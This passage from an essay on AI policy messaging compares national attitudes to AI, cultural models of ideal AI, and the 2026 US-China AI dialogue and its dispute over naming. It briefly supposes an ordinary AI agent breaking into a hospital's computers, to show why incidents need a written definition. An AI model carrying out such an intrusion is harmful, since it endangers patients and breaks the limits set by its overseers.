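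Uncertainty avoidance does not explain the conjoint results well either. Respondents in Germany (65 on Hofstede's index) and the United Kingdom (35) both strongly preferred safety, while those in Brazil (76) preferred it less. Wilczek and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that Americans, who score fairly low, favour industry-led regulation and that Germans favour government regulation. In the 2025 experiment, both groups preferred government to firms. The studies asked different questions, but an advocate could not safely choose a message for Americans based on the country's score.

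### What people want AI to be

Another explanation is that people hold different cultural models, or shared assumptions about how people relate to the world, which may shape what they expect of technology. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Chunchen Xu, Xiao Ge and colleagues distinguish two such models. In the independent model, which they associate with European American culture, a person is separate from the environment and acts on it, so a good machine is a tool under its owner's control. In the interdependent model, which they associate with Chinese culture, people and their surroundings influence one another, so a machine with some influence of its own may seem less strange.

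The researchers ran two surveys in which people described the AI they would ideally want, for example to manage a household. Compared with European Americans, Chinese participants thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it, and were more likely to prefer AI that could influence people. African Americans had preferences similar to those of both other groups. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

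These survey findings are more useful for writing messages than an uncertainty score. "Keep people in charge of AI" might appeal more to European Americans, and "AI that people can live with safely" more to Chinese audiences. But the surveys were about ideal products, not laws. Someone may want a warm, talkative household assistant and still expect its maker to report a serious accident. President Xi Jinping has also called for AI to remain "under human control", so the surveys are not good evidence that "Keep people in charge of AI" would fail in China.

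The results for African Americans illustrate how an average for the United States can hide differences between groups of Americans. An average for any group can also hide differences between its members. Suppose one country averages 60 and another 50 on a 100-point scale of caution, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. If researchers picked one person at random from each country, the person from the first country would be the more cautious only about 64 per cent of the time. A campaign that judged people's caution by their country's average would therefore get more than a third of such comparisons wrong.

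National averages also leave out differences in worldview within a country. A Polish individualist and a Polish egalitarian have the same national uncertainty score but may object to a licence for opposite reasons. An advocate in Poland would have to measure the differences between Poles, using survey statements that form a consistent scale in Polish. Some of the American statements did not form one in Seoul.

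### Two names for one dialogue

The United States and China used different names for the official AI talks they announced after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

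The White House claimed more agreement on terminology than Beijing confirmed. It said Trump and Xi had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* quotes Trump as writing that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. When reporters asked about it, a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), but did not adopt the term. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that two days later another spokesman still referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

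The two accounts of the plan itself were much closer. Both included an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and a round of talks in November. Each government could announce the plan at home in its own words. This resembles Sunstein's agreement without shared reasons, although here the two sides differed over a label and did not have to state their reasons.

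Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. When the leaders met, details of the channel were still due "in the coming days", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would contain, when they would come or how they would apply.

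In the most specific account, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that the technology should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two phrases differ in scope, because choosing a single target is a military decision but may not be a major action. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general. In it, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

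Both names remained in use, and the difference did not stop the talks. But the agreement should not be credited to the names. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments then called the technology artificial intelligence. Both governments also had other reasons to cooperate in 2026, including a trade truce they wanted to preserve.

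The governments' different names for the dialogue could cause trouble when officials apply the agreement. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which may not exist yet, while Bessent used "SI" for AI in general. If an ordinary AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, an official who took the American name in the researchers' sense could argue that the channel does not cover the incident. A written definition of an incident would solve this, whatever each government calls the dialogue.

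The names also didn't settle who should govern AI. China wanted the United Nations to have a central role, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation, as Veja reports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, days before the meeting, Washington had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. A conflict over computing power will make compute reporting particularly hard to share across borders, because each side would want to know the other's capacity and hide its own.

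### Which American findings are likely to travel

The evidence is strongest for the general appeal of safety, which appeared in both rich and poorer countries, though less clearly in China and India. American participants resembled British and German ones. An advocate abroad could reasonably begin with what a rule protects people from. The advice about accuracy also applies everywhere, but how to apply it depends on the law. The European Union already requires notification based on computing power, so an advocate there has to defend or improve that requirement, while an American advocate has to argue for creating one.

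Kahan's idea that a remedy affects how people judge evidence has some support outside the United States, because his geoengineering experiment included England. But part of the result appeared only among Americans, and England is culturally close to the United States, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people in Brazil or India would respond.

Arguments about who should regulate AI need to be retested in each country. Promising government oversight suits the average preference in China, Germany and Britain but could put off some people in Brazil, where the average preference leaned slightly towards firms. Brazilians and South Africans favoured private authority mainly for AI at work, so one message may not suit every use of AI even within those countries. Appealing to international cooperation would fit the average preference in five of the seven countries, but not in China or the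 United States. Chinese answers about government should be read with caution, because people in an autocracy may not feel free to say they prefer something else.

The findings on party cues depend most on American politics, because Trump and Biden voters each had one leader to follow and one to oppose. In Germany, several parties usually share power, and two that disagree on taxes may jointly sponsor a reporting law. In Britain, a frame may have to win over both Green and Reform UK voters, and neither party corresponds to the Democrats or Republicans. In China, no party can lawfully oppose the ruling party, so an experiment comparing rival parties' cues would make little sense.

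Phrases such as "trust but verify" and "states' rights" have American associations that a German audience may not share. The mix of hierarchy and individualism that Kahan links to American conservatives may also be rare in countries where traditional parties favour a strong welfare state.

A researcher could repeat the proposed experiment on one reporting clause in each country, using local values and party names and an accurate account of local law. With about 2,000 people per country, as in the seven-country study, split into four groups of 500, the experiment could detect an interaction of about 0.25 of a standard deviation. It could therefore find a large cultural difference but not a small one.
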